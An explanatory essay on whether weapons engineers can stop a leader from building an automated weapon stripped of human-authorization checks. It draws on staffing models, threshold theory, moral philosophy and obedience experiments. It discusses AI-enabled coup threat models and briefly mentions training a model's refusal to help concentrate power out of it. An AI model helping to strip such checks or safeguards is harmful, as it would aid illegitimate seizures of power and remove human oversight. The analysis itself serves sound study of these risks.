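# Can engineers and defense technical staff refuse to build a replacement automated weapon?

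## The question: who must cooperate to build a replacement weapon

Armed forces are giving machines more of the work soldiers used to do, including finding targets and firing on them. One proposed safeguard is to require several people to approve an automated force's orders before it acts. This rule restrains a ruler only while the ruler has no other force to use, and someone who controls a defense budget can commission another. Engineers, testers and factory workers would have to build it. People have long asked whether weapons workers can stop a project by refusing to work on it, or can only delay it or draw public attention to it, and automation has made that question more important.

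Suppose a state's army consists largely of armed drones and ground robots. Each has an authorization check, a technical or procedural requirement that one or more people approve before an automated weapon uses force. The leader orders the army to use force against a parliament or a crowd, and the officials whose approval is required refuse. The leader then orders a replacement weapon, a newly built automated weapon whose makers leave out the authorization check. It may be a lethal autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack, but it doesn't have to be. A drone that fires whenever the leader alone presses a button also lacks the check.

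Checks of this kind are still mostly proposals. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) suggests requiring several people to approve orders before large groups of autonomous weapons can act together. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could block unlawful orders.

A leader can remove a purely procedural check without engineers. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The leader needs technical staff only if the weapon physically will not arm without three people's cryptographic keys, because a memo cannot remove that check. Technical staff are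 the researchers, engineers, testers, production workers and maintainers who build a weapon and keep it working.

### Why the builders come last

Rulers have always depended on other people to use force for them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, describes the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required. Soldiers had to follow orders, officials had to carry out policies, and citizens had to comply. When enough of them refused, the power grab became difficult or impossible.

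In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and, as Won recounts in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (2025), ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament. Other soldiers had orders to secure the servers of the National Election Commission. The Korea Times (2024) reported that a major who balked at this was allegedly beaten severely and had to go anyway. Once there, the soldiers stalled, in part by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, until the National Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law. They removed no servers. A lawmaker credited their passive resistance, though the vote could have ended the operation by itself. For engineers, the episode shows that stalling can continue after open refusal fails. The alleged beating ended the major's refusal but didn't stop the soldiers from working slowly,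 and a few hours' delay was useful because the National Assembly could act in that time.

In a statement carried by Common Dreams (2012), Human Rights Watch and a Harvard clinic argued that fully autonomous weapons would undermine the non-legal checks on killing civilians, and that autocrats could turn these weapons on their own people. Militaries have since moved in that direction. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) interprets their official statements and announced projects as aiming to take human soldiers out of direct combat roles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and that it is unclear whether military AI can leave room for the same sort of disobedience.

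Davidson made the point about the United States in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so a president would find it very hard to enlist them in a coup. Robots have no such attitudes unless somebody programs them in. Davidson thinks it might be entirely legal under current law to program robots simply to obey the commander in chief. If so, an engineer who refuses to build such a robot may not be able to call the order unlawful.

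Soldiers were never a perfect check on coups, because plotters do not need most of them. Plotters succeed by persuading the rest of the military that they have already won. Forethought cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In the AXRP interview, Davidson estimated that an automated coup would need perhaps a tenth of the force, if the other nine tenths default to inaction in a crisis. An authorization check makes inaction the default, so the rule that stops the leader from using the main army could also keep that army idle while a few hundred unchecked drones surround the parliament. The replacement force may therefore be small, which would reduce the number of people needed to build it.

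Because the leader doesn't need soldiers and has bypassed the authorizers, the builders are almost the last people who must cooperate before the new force exists. Someone must also release the money, which in most governments involves more than one office.

### The work and the people who do it

The arrangements in the table are broadly those of the United States.

| Work | Who does it today | What changes without the check |
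|---|---|---|
| Training or adapting the AI model | AI companies, specialist defense software firms, some government laboratories | Possibly a great deal, if the model's training leads it to refuse |
| Integration with vehicle and munition | Engineers at weapons contractors, under military program offices | The arming and release logic, where the check sits |
| Testing | Contractor test teams, then military testers on government ranges | Test plans no longer include the approval step |
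| Production | Factory workers at contractors and their suppliers, including contractor-run ammunition plants | Almost nothing |
| Maintenance | Uniformed technicians, civilian depot workers, manufacturers' representatives | Little, apart from software updates |

Most people on a weapons program would do the same job whether or not the finished weapon had an authorization check. A machinist, for example, would make the same motor housing. The people who would notice a missing check are mainly the integration engineers, the testers and whoever writes the requirements, perhaps a few dozen people in a program that employs thousands. Model training is a partial exception. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" needed to concentrate power illegitimately, and to refuse to help. If a leader's engineers start from a model trained this way, the leader needs someone to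 train that refusal out, or needs a different model.

Not all of the work has to be done well. A leader in a hurry can cut testing short and accept more failures, and a weapon for use against civilians may not have to perform as well as one for use against an enemy army. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that even the threat of autonomous weapons could frighten people out of protesting under an abusive government. Production ranges from specialized plants that make guided missiles to small workshops in Ukraine that assemble attack drones from commercial parts. Maintainers cannot prevent the weapons from being built, but the number in working order will fall if no one repairs them.

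### What staff can do

Staff who object can refuse openly, resign, work slowly or badly, expose the project, or organize others. These options differ a good deal in what objectors stand to lose and whom they must depend on.

An open refusal shows the employer whom to replace or punish, but it also shows colleagues that they are not alone, which a quiet excuse would not. Resignation removes the person's skills from the project and ends their part in it, along with any access they had. Forethought cites the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973 as an example of officials refusing an order they thought unethical. President Nixon wanted the special prosecutor in the Watergate affair dismissed. The attorney general resigned rather than do it and the deputy attorney general also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order that same night. The refusals didn't prevent the dismissal,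 but the publicity badly damaged Nixon, who had to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks.

Slow or bad work suits people under threat because they do not have to announce it. But competent testers will catch much of it, and a defect they miss may make the weapon kill the wrong people rather than fail to fire. Exposure means telling a legislature, a court, a journalist or the regular armed forces. One person can do it, even someone the employer could quickly replace. Organizing is the slowest option and the easiest for an employer to notice early, but it can turn people who are individually replaceable into a group that the project cannot do without.

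### Four conditions for a veto

A veto is a refusal that stops a project, as distinct from one that only delays it, raises its cost or makes it public. Technical staff have one only if four things are true together:

1. They know what they are building.
2. The project needs them.
3. They can bear the cost of refusing.
4. Enough of them refuse together.

The number of refusals needed to stop a project depends on how many people could do the work and how many the job requires. If ten people in the country can integrate the targeting software and the job takes four, the work can go ahead after six refusals but not after seven. The blocking group, the smallest set of staff whose joint refusal would stop the project, is therefore seven. With *n* qualified people and *k* places to fill, it is *n* − *k* + 1. An engineer who knows that exactly six others have refused is pivotal, meaning that their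 choice decides the outcome. Engineers rarely know how many others have refused, and one who expects to make no difference can use the replacement excuse: "if I do not do it, someone else will."

Replaceability is how quickly and how well an employer can replace someone who refuses or leaves, and it directly affects the second condition. If the leader finds ten more qualified integrators, the blocking group rises from seven to seventeen, so the fourth condition also gets harder to meet. Tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice that documents do not fully convey, is largely what limits replaceability. AI systems that can do the engineering themselves would make engineers easier to replace.

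A government can also replace a whole company. Forethought counted contract terms among the safeguards that would be hard to remove, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But in February 2026 the US government switched suppliers. Anthropic had refused to allow its AI to be used in fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the company be designated a supply chain risk. Human Rights Watch reports that he swiftly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" terms. These terms let a government use an AI system for anything the law allows, with no further limits set by the supplier.

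Coercion means making staff work by threatening their liberty, livelihood, family or life. It weakens the third condition, and also the fourth, because organizers are the obvious people to punish first. It is less effective at making staff do their best work. A guard can see whether an engineer is at the desk, but only another engineer, who may be equally unwilling, can judge whether the code is as good as it could be.

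Compartmentalization divides the work so that each person knows only a part and may not know what the whole is for. The first condition therefore fails for most of the staff. Joint refusal is also harder, because people who may not discuss their work cannot easily discover that they share an objection to it. But somebody has to fit the parts together, and the more strictly a program divides its knowledge, the more it depends on the few who hold all of it. The leader can select those few for loyalty, pay them well or threaten them, all of which are much easier with a few people than with several thousand.

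### Workers as potential whistleblowers

Forethought treats the number of people needed for weapons work as a safeguard. It argues that building a significant military force today takes so many people so long that secrecy is "virtually impossible," and that others would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge a national military. It fears that this safeguard will disappear once AI can do both the mental and the physical labor, because someone with exclusive access to that AI could design and manufacture weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow."

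The part about the present is convincing for a private army, which has to hide from the state, but weaker for the leader in this scenario, who can use state secrecy. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most of the public learned of it when the United States dropped the bomb. Forethought partly recognizes this difficulty, noting that a head of state could abuse procurement procedures to build a personal guard. The leader could also openly describe the replacement weapon as a border defense system. A whistleblower would then have to tell someone with the power and the will to act that the authorization check is missing and what the leader means to do without it.

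Exposure requires only two of the four conditions. A whistleblower need not be hard to replace or act with anyone else, but must still know about the weapon and be able to bear the consequences of exposing it. Compartmentalization and coercion therefore remain serious obstacles.

### What each kind of evidence can show

There is no public record of a government ordering a replacement weapon because its own authorizers had refused. The evidence comes from related cases and covers some of the four conditions better than others. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate how large a blocking group must be and when joining one is rational, but the results depend on the assumptions they supply. Laboratory experiments can isolate a single influence, such as dividing a harmful task or telling participants that others will do it if they decline, but the stakes are small and participants'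 careers are not at risk. Surveys record how engineers expect they would act, and those expectations are probably too favorable.

Protests at technology companies involve real jobs and contracts, but they take place where quitting is legal and another employer is often hiring, so they provide little evidence about coercion. The best evidence on coercion comes from weapons programs under dictatorships, though much of that record depends on the later testimony of scientists with reputations to protect. American programs are more useful for studying secrecy. Statistical studies of institutions that suddenly lost their experts come closest to measuring how replaceable experts are, but they usually count scientific papers, and a drop in papers does not show that a weapon would fail. Law determines which refusals a state may punish and what work it may compel. It is much less certain how far the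 law would protect anyone from a leader who is already trying to get around a refusal.

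## Theory: when refusal stops a project, and whether it should

### Power that depends on other people

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on the claim that rulers have no power of their own. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources they draw it from: authority, people who obey, those people's skills and knowledge, habits of obedience, material resources, and the means of punishment. All six depend on cooperation, which people can withdraw. How far a refusal thwarts a ruler depends on how many people and institutions refuse and how much the ruler needs them.

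An automated army changes some items on this list more than others. The ruler needs fewer obedient people, and machines can do some of the punishing. But the ruler still needs people's skills and knowledge, at least until AI can do the engineering. Demonstrators facing armed drones have nothing the ruler needs, but they may have friends and relatives among the people who write the targeting software. The peace researcher Johan Galtung used the term "the great chain of nonviolence" for this indirect influence, in which people the ruler does not depend on work through people the ruler does depend on.

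Sharp thought isolated refusals would achieve little. Rulers can deal one by one with people who have no organization of their own, so resistance has to be collective and continue under punishment. Sharp also thought rulers need more than grudging compliance, which matters a good deal in engineering.

Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objected that the theory treats consent too much as an individual choice and neglects bureaucracy, the division of labor and technology. If a factory's employees walk out, the company can typically replace them without much difficulty. Sharp could reply that his theory already makes a refusal's effect depend on how much the ruler needs the people refusing. But the theory offers no way to estimate that need, though a rough estimate is possible for a weapons project.

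### A simple staffing model

Suppose a project needs *k* people and the country has *n* who are qualified. Each refuses with probability *p*, without regard to what the others do. The project goes ahead if at least *k* are willing. The chance of exactly *i* willing people is the number of ways to choose *i* from *n*, written C(*n*, *i*), multiplied by the probability of each such combination. Adding up all the cases with enough people gives:

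P(enough staff) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × (1 − *p*)^*i* × *p*^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

Suppose *p*, the probability that an engineer refuses, is 0.3. This figure is only for illustration, though surveys have tried to measure the real one. In a pool of 2,000 ordinary software engineers, about 1,400 would be willing to work on the project, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than about 40. If the project needs 50 engineers, the chance of finding too few is negligible.

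Now suppose the project needs 8 specialists and the country has 10. It can proceed with 8, 9 or 10 willing people:

- exactly 8: 45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² = 23.3 percent
- exactly 9: 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 = 12.1 percent
- all 10: 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8 percent

The total is about 38 percent. The same share of people object in both cases, but the first project will almost certainly find its staff and the second probably won't.

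| Qualified people | Places | Chance that each refuses | Chance of enough staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 | 30% | Practically 100% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 90% | Practically 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 30% | 38% |
| 10 | 8 | 10% | 93% |
| 12 | 8 | 30% | 72% |
| 15 | 8 | 30% | 95% |
| 10 | 6 | 30% | 85% |

As a rule of thumb, a project is likely to run short of staff once the share who refuse exceeds 1 − *k*/*n*, the share it can spare. This threshold is 97.5 percent for the software engineers and 20 percent for the specialists. Persuading another tenth of the software engineers to object would make no difference unless nearly all of them objected already. The scarcity of the skill therefore matters much more than the share who object.

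The lower rows show what a leader can do about refusals. Adding five qualified specialists, perhaps hired abroad or trained from neighboring fields, raises the chance that the project goes ahead from 38 to 95 percent. Better tools that let six people do the work of eight raise it to 85 percent. The leader can also use high pay or threats to persuade the ten people already there. If that lowers the refusal rate from 30 to 10 percent, the project will very probably go ahead.

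In the model, the pool of qualified people is fixed and everyone in it is equally good. The model also ends at hiring, so it cannot represent someone who accepts the job and then works badly.

### When one missing part ruins the whole

A weapon needs several kinds of specialist, and a surplus of one kind does not make up for a shortage of another. If a project needs three specialties, each with 8 places, 10 qualified people and a 0.38 chance of being filled, its chance of filling all three is 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38, or under 6 percent.

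The economist Michael Kremer modeled production with this property in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named the theory after the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. In the model, a product requires a series of tasks, and a worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's maximum value that can be expected to survive that worker's task. Leaving aside capital, the product's expected value is its maximum value multiplied by each worker's *q*.

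With ten workers at a skill level of 0.95, the product keeps about 60 percent of its maximum value. If a worker at 0.5 replaces one of them, it keeps about 32 percent, even though the other nine work as well as before. A single worker at zero reduces the product's value to zero. Kremer assumes that an employer cannot make up for low skill by hiring more workers, since two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

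Kremer was explaining wages and the gap between rich and poor countries, and did not discuss refusal. Applied to a weapons project, his model implies that a leader can fill every post and still get a poor weapon if the specialists who refuse are much better than their replacements. It also implies that reluctant staff have some power after they accept the job. In a version where workers complete tasks in sequence, later mistakes destroy more finished work, which would make integration engineers especially important. But working in stages also lets people catch faults before passing the work on.

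How closely a weapon resembles the shuttle depends on the kind of fault. In Kremer's model, firms cannot replace quality with quantity within one production chain, but they can run as many chains as they like. If a third of the drones fail because of bad soldering, the leader can order 50% more to make up for it. But an error in the targeting software affects every drone, so ordering more does not help. Losing one expert is also unlikely to reduce the weapon's value to zero. A crude weapon may be enough against an unarmed crowd, so the O-ring model probably overstates the effect of a refusal in the case that matters most here.

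### Why the first refusal matters

The staffing model's least realistic assumption is that people decide independently. Colleagues talk, read the same news and watch what happens to whoever objects first. Suppose, at the other extreme, that everyone always decides alike, with a 30 percent chance that they all refuse. Both projects then fail 30 percent of the time, up from practically never for the one needing 50 people from 2,000 and down from 62 percent for the one needing 8 from 10. People who are easy to replace therefore need to act together to stop a project. Among scarce specialists, acting together can make refusal less effective, because a project that a few independent objectors would have stopped goes ahead if they follow the majority and accept.

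In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a person's decision to act can depend on how many others have acted. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. An engineer with a threshold of zero refuses alone, while one with a threshold of five waits until five colleagues have refused.

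The project needs eight of the ten specialists, so three refusals block it. Suppose seven will never refuse, and the other three have thresholds of zero, one and two. The first refuses, which is enough for the second, and their two refusals are enough for the third, so the project stops. If the second specialist's threshold is two instead of one, the first still refuses, but the other two both wait for a second refusal, and the project hires its eight. One specialist becoming slightly more cautious, perhaps because of a mortgage, can therefore let the project go ahead, even if nobody's opinion of the weapon has changed.

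Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed. The same arithmetic applies to larger groups. P2P Foundation's *Thresholds and abrupt social change* describes a community where about 10 percent would take to the street even if they expected nobody else there. Their presence raises the total to 14 percent, which raises it to 19, and so on until nobody new joins. There may be more than one such stopping point, which *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes as the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on similar models at about the same time. The same workforce could therefore settle at almost nobody refusing or almost everybody, depending on how it started.

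The economist Timur Kuran argued that people hide what they think when dissent is dangerous, so they underestimate how many others agree with them. A regime can therefore look secure until shortly before it falls. In a laboratory where most of the staff privately dislike the project, each may believe they are the only one. An open refusal weakens that belief and adds one to the number of known objectors, while a resignation "for family reasons" does neither.

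An employer who understands this will try to keep departures quiet, settle quickly with the first objector, and separate teams. Punishing the objector in public is riskier. It raises other people's thresholds by showing them the consequences, but it also lets them know that somebody refused.

Threshold models are better at explaining past cascades than predicting new ones, because observers usually learn people's thresholds by watching them act. This leaves a leader unsure whether the staff will comply and the first objector unsure whether anyone will follow.

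### "If I do not do it, someone else will"

The standard example of the replacement excuse comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and cannot find work, and the strain is harming his wife and small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If George declines, the laboratory will carry on, and the job will go to someone without his scruples who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

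Utilitarianism judges acts by their total effect on everyone's well-being. Williams argues that, on that view, George should obviously take the job, since his family gains and the research goes more slowly. Williams objects that this reasoning leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* warns against reading the story as a proof that George must refuse. Williams was asking what sort of considerations should go into the decision, not only which answer is right.

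Jonathan Glover took the excuse more seriously in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It," a 1975 essay that appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). Glover's scientist is also considering chemical weapons work, and is right that somebody else would do it. Asking what would happen if everyone took such jobs doesn't help, because the scientist's act, fully described, is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone did only that, the outcome would be the same. Glover's better answer is to count all the consequences. The scientist could do something useful instead, while the rival, if turned down, might not. Accepting the job also makes the work more respectable among colleagues and makes it harder for the scientist to campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.

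Glover considers the plan of taking the job and working as slowly as possible without being fired. This might do some good, but it requires constant deceit, and Glover doubts that people can confine a habit of lying to one part of their lives. The side effects do not always favor refusal, however. For an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, they may favor taking the job.

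Whether the excuse is even true depends on the size of the pool. In the example of ten specialists, one engineer's refusal decides the outcome if exactly two of the other nine refuse. With *p* at 0.3 and independent choices, the chance of that is about 27 percent. Someone with a one-in-four chance of stopping the weapon cannot honestly claim that refusing makes no difference. For one of the 2,000 software engineers the chance is practically zero, and the excuse is correct as far as staffing goes. It can also make itself true. If three of the ten would refuse but each takes the job because the others surely will, their shared belief is what fills the posts. (Experimenters have tested how much the excuse affects what people do.)

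Even a refusal that cannot stop the project may slow it. Glover separates sharp thresholds, such as winning an election, from harms that are a matter of degree. In one example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers again lose their whole lunches, though no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Filling the eighth post is a sharp threshold, but delay is a matter of degree. If 20 refusals together delay a project by two months, each accounts for about three days.

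The strongest reason for thinking that the builders of a replacement weapon are in a better position than George is that their refusal may delay the weapon until it is too late to use. George's laboratory had no deadline, so a few days' delay would have been worth little. But a leader who wants to disperse a parliament before it votes needs the weapon by then. If the vote is in June, it doesn't help the leader that someone else will finish the weapon by October.

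It is harder to judge whether others will follow. Williams dismissed the effect of George's example on other chemists, because George's situation is not public and they have probably already made up their minds. That is plausible for a lone job applicant, but much less so for a member of a ten-person team whose colleagues are waiting to see what happens. Glover calls repeated influence of this kind a spiral and thinks people often underrate it, though nobody can predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will move.

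Some people would refuse even if they knew it would change nothing. Glover names this view after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, whose Nobel lecture praised the person who will not take part in a lie even if the lie comes to rule the world. Glover objects that it may preserve one person's integrity at other people's expense. If George refuses and a more zealous chemist takes the job, George's integrity does not help the victims of the gas. Glover still admires people who act this way and notes that Solzhenitsyn's own defiance did much good that no calculation could have predicted. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, goes further than either philosopher and argues that such research is wrong by both utilitarian and duty-based standards.

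Williams and Glover disagree about whether complicity matters in itself, but both would want to know whether an engineer who refuses would be replaced by someone worse. A leader's engineers may not know this. If the likely replacement is a zealot who will leave out the safety features, someone who cares only about consequences has a real reason to stay.

### Should engineers have this power?

A blocking group of three can stop a good weapon as easily as a bad one. A government answers to voters for its defense policy and may know of threats that it cannot discuss. If three specialists prevent it from building an air defense system, they overrule millions of voters who did not elect them and cannot remove them. The specialists might also be wrong, or paid by another country. Finlay writes of "unarmed coups" in *Deconstructing Nonviolence and the War Machine*, and the same worry applies here.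 If organized noncooperation is as powerful as its supporters believe, people can also use it against a legitimate government.

Defenders of refusal answer that declining to take part is different from giving orders. An engineer who refuses cannot choose another weapon, redirect the budget or command the army. The government keeps all its powers and may hire someone else. Similarly, most people accept that a doctor may decline to carry out executions, and they don't regard that refusal as control over the prisons.

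That answer is convincing when the government can replace the people who refuse, but that is also when refusal accomplishes least. It is weaker when no replacements exist, because if a government's only three specialists refuse, the result is the same as a formal veto. Organizing makes the problem worse, because people who coordinate to stop a policy are doing more than keeping their own consciences clear.

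The democratic objection to refusal assumes that the order expresses the decision of an elected government acting within its powers. It is weaker when a leader wants a new weapon because the authorizers would not approve an attack on parliament, since that leader is trying to escape the limits that make the government legitimate. If the legislature created the authorization check, engineers who refuse to leave it out are upholding an elected body's decision against one official. Sharp similarly argues that a society can restrain its rulers only if it contains groups able to act independently of them.

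Real orders will seldom be so clear. The authorizers may have refused a lawful order out of excessive caution or for partisan reasons, and the leader may have a good case for replacing the system. The law may not require the check. An engineer who works on one component and has been given a cover story about border defense will struggle to tell which of these is true. This is a reason to prefer refusals that pass the question to someone with the authority to answer it. Engineers who stop work until a court or legislative committee has reviewed the order make a smaller claim than engineers who mean to stop the weapon whatever those bodies decide. But their approach depends on a court or legislature that the leader has not yet captured.

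## Laboratory experiments on refusal, divided work and replaceability

The staffing model gave each engineer a fixed chance of refusing, but in laboratory experiments the share of people who refuse varies greatly with how the experimenter arranges the task, even when the harm stays the same. An employer has similar control over a weapons project because it decides who does which part of the work and what they hear about their colleagues.

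### Doing only part of a harmful task

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on refusal at Yale University in the early 1960s. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the basic procedure, in which 40 participants each played a teacher who punished a learner's mistakes with electric shocks. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. An experimenter told the teacher to keep moving up a row of 30 switches, whose labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock." Twenty-six participants continued to the last switch, and the other 14 stopped earlier.

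*The Perils of Obedience* reports a version of Milgram's experiment that is closer to engineering work. The participant read out the test questions and someone else pressed the switches. Thirty-seven of 40 participants stayed to the end, and they said afterward that the man at the switch was responsible. Most people on a weapons program are in a similar position, since whoever writes the navigation software never fires the weapon. This version put participants further from the harm, but they may also have assumed that the experimenter could easily find someone else to read the questions.

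Blass (1999) reviewed an obedience experiment in which Kilham and Mann (1974) divided the teacher's job between pairs of Australian students. One student passed on the experimenter's order and the other pressed the switch. About 54 percent of those who passed on the order obeyed to the end, compared with 28 percent of those who pressed the switch. Managers who relay an order to leave out the authorization check may therefore comply more readily than the integration engineer who has to delete it. That engineer is also likely to be one of the hardest people to replace. An employer could respond by dividing the deletion into several harmless-looking changes.

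Milgram's results have serious weaknesses. Researchers who listened to recordings in his Yale archive found that the experimenter often departed from the script and argued with people who wanted to stop. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, only a little over half of participants said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and those who refused to continue were more likely to have believed it. Obedience might have been lower if everyone had been convinced.

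The figure of 26 out of 40 also comes from only one of Milgram's conditions. Across 21 of them, with 740 participants in all, 43.6 percent gave the maximum shock. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, told people to make increasingly hostile comments to another participant who failed at a task, and only 30 percent followed the orders throughout.

Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they handed over responsibility to the person in charge. *Working Toward the Experimenter* argues that they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals and were trying to help. If that is right, a leader will get more from engineers by persuading them that the weapon protects the country than by giving orders. Engineers who stopped believing in that purpose would also be more likely to refuse.

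### Colleagues, rival authorities and absent supervisors

In another version of Milgram's experiment, the participant worked beside two other teachers, both actors, who refused to continue partway through. Thirty-six of 40 participants then refused as well. If these participants were similar to the 40 in the basic version, about a third would have refused alone and over half needed one or two others to refuse first. In terms of Granovetter's threshold model, most of the group had thresholds of two or less.

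One person's refusal may not be enough to make others refuse. Miller's *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* discusses Jerry Burger's replication, which stopped the procedure at 150 volts to spare participants distress. About 70 percent were ready to continue past that point. Among others who first watched one person refuse, about 63 percent were ready to continue, and the difference was not statistically significant. The early cutoff gave Burger's participants less time to become uneasy, which may explain part of the contrast with Milgram's results. Still, the two studies suggest that an employer gains a good deal by settling with the first objector before a second one appears.

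Disagreement among the people in charge had an even larger effect. When Milgram had two experimenters of equal standing disagree, one telling participants to continue and the other telling them to stop, practically everyone stopped. Engineers would be in a comparable position if a court or legislature forbade the replacement weapon while the leader demanded it, but only if they knew of the ban and regarded whichever body issued it as the leader's equal.

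Milgram also had the experimenter leave the room and give orders by telephone. Far fewer people continued to the maximum shock, and some gave weaker shocks than they claimed. Giving weaker shocks is the laboratory version of deliberately working slowly or badly, and participants did it without organizing once the experimenter could not see them.

### What people say they would do

At a university in the Netherlands, an experimenter told 149 students about a planned study of sensory deprivation that had badly frightened earlier participants. The experimenter asked each student to write an enthusiastic statement that would recruit other students and not mention the dangers, then left the room. Students could comply, refuse, or report the study to a university research committee by putting a form in a mailbox. Seventy-seven percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported it.

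A separate group of 138 students read about the situation and predicted what they would do. Only 4 percent expected to comply, and nearly two thirds expected to report the study. Milgram had found a similar error when he described his procedure to psychiatrists, who predicted that about one person in a thousand would continue to the end. Surveys in which engineers say they would refuse military work probably overstate refusal too, though perhaps by less, since many engineers have already thought about that choice.

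Reporting the study was unusually easy for the students, who needed no journalist or lawyer and had no job to lose, yet fewer than one in ten did it. But a large project doesn't need a high rate of whistleblowing for someone to report a problem. If 30 people know that the authorization check is missing and each independently has a 9 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 94 percent. Each engineer would be much less likely to report it if doing so meant prison.

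The researchers found no significant differences in personality between students who complied, those who refused and those who reported. A leader who wanted to screen out future objectors would therefore get little help from a personality questionnaire, although there were too few refusers to rule out modest differences.

### When someone else will do it

The best-known test of the replacement excuse is a 2013 experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, who offered German students money in return for the death of a mouse. According to Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, 45.9 percent accepted €10 when deciding alone. In a market where buyers and sellers bargained over money and a completed trade killed a mouse, 75.9 percent were willing to trade at that price or less.

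Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, but their comparison was flawed because people made the individual choice once and the market choice repeatedly. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result, then added versions that separated repetition from trading and found that repetition caused the difference. This is hardly reassuring for a weapons project, since an employer can also ask the same reluctant engineer repeatedly.

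Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse more directly. When 124 students each decided alone between receiving €10 and saving one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money. Another 128 students decided simultaneously in groups of eight. Each student who chose the money received €10, but one such choice was enough to kill all eight of the group's mice. A student who expected somebody else to take the money could therefore reason that refusing would cost €10 and save no mice. In the groups, 58.6 percent took the money, and all the groups' mice were killed.

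The group rule accounts for most of those deaths. If students in groups had refused at the same 54 percent rate as those who decided alone, all eight would have refused in fewer than 1 percent of groups. Nearly all the mice would therefore have died even without the excuse, although it did make people behave worse. The project had eight qualified people and one place to fill, so the blocking group was all eight. That resembles the 2,000 software engineers more than the ten specialists.

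The experiment is more informative about the specialists when it turns to what students believed. Those who thought they were more likely to be pivotal were much less likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple rule. Let *c* be the moral cost of the harm to a student, measured in multiples of the value of €10 to that student, and let *b* be the student's estimate of the chance of being pivotal. Refusing prevents the harm only with probability *b*, so its expected moral benefit is *b* × *c*, while it costs one unit of money. A student who cares about consequences will take the money if:

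*c* ≤ 1 / *b*

A student who decides alone has *b* = 1 and refuses whenever the harm matters more than the money. At *b* = 0.1, the harm must matter more than ten times as much. One of the ten specialists in the staffing example had about a 27 percent chance of being pivotal and should refuse if the harm matters nearly four times as much as what the job offers. That standard is hard to meet for a mouse's death but seems easy to meet for an attack on a parliament, unless the engineer would lose their own liberty by refusing.

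Some students did not follow this rule. Of those who were certain they would not be pivotal, 17.9 percent refused the money anyway, acting as Solzhenitsyn recommended.

To see whether the result depended on mice, the researchers replaced them with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Students could take €10 or let the charity have €15 for each person in the decision. They then unexpectedly faced the same choice again. Another 240 students chose one after another and could see what earlier members of their group had done.

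| Share who took the money | Deciding alone | Eight deciding at once | Eight deciding in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 46.0% | 58.6% | not tested |
| Charity, first time | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| Charity, second time | almost unchanged | 70.8% | 86.3% |

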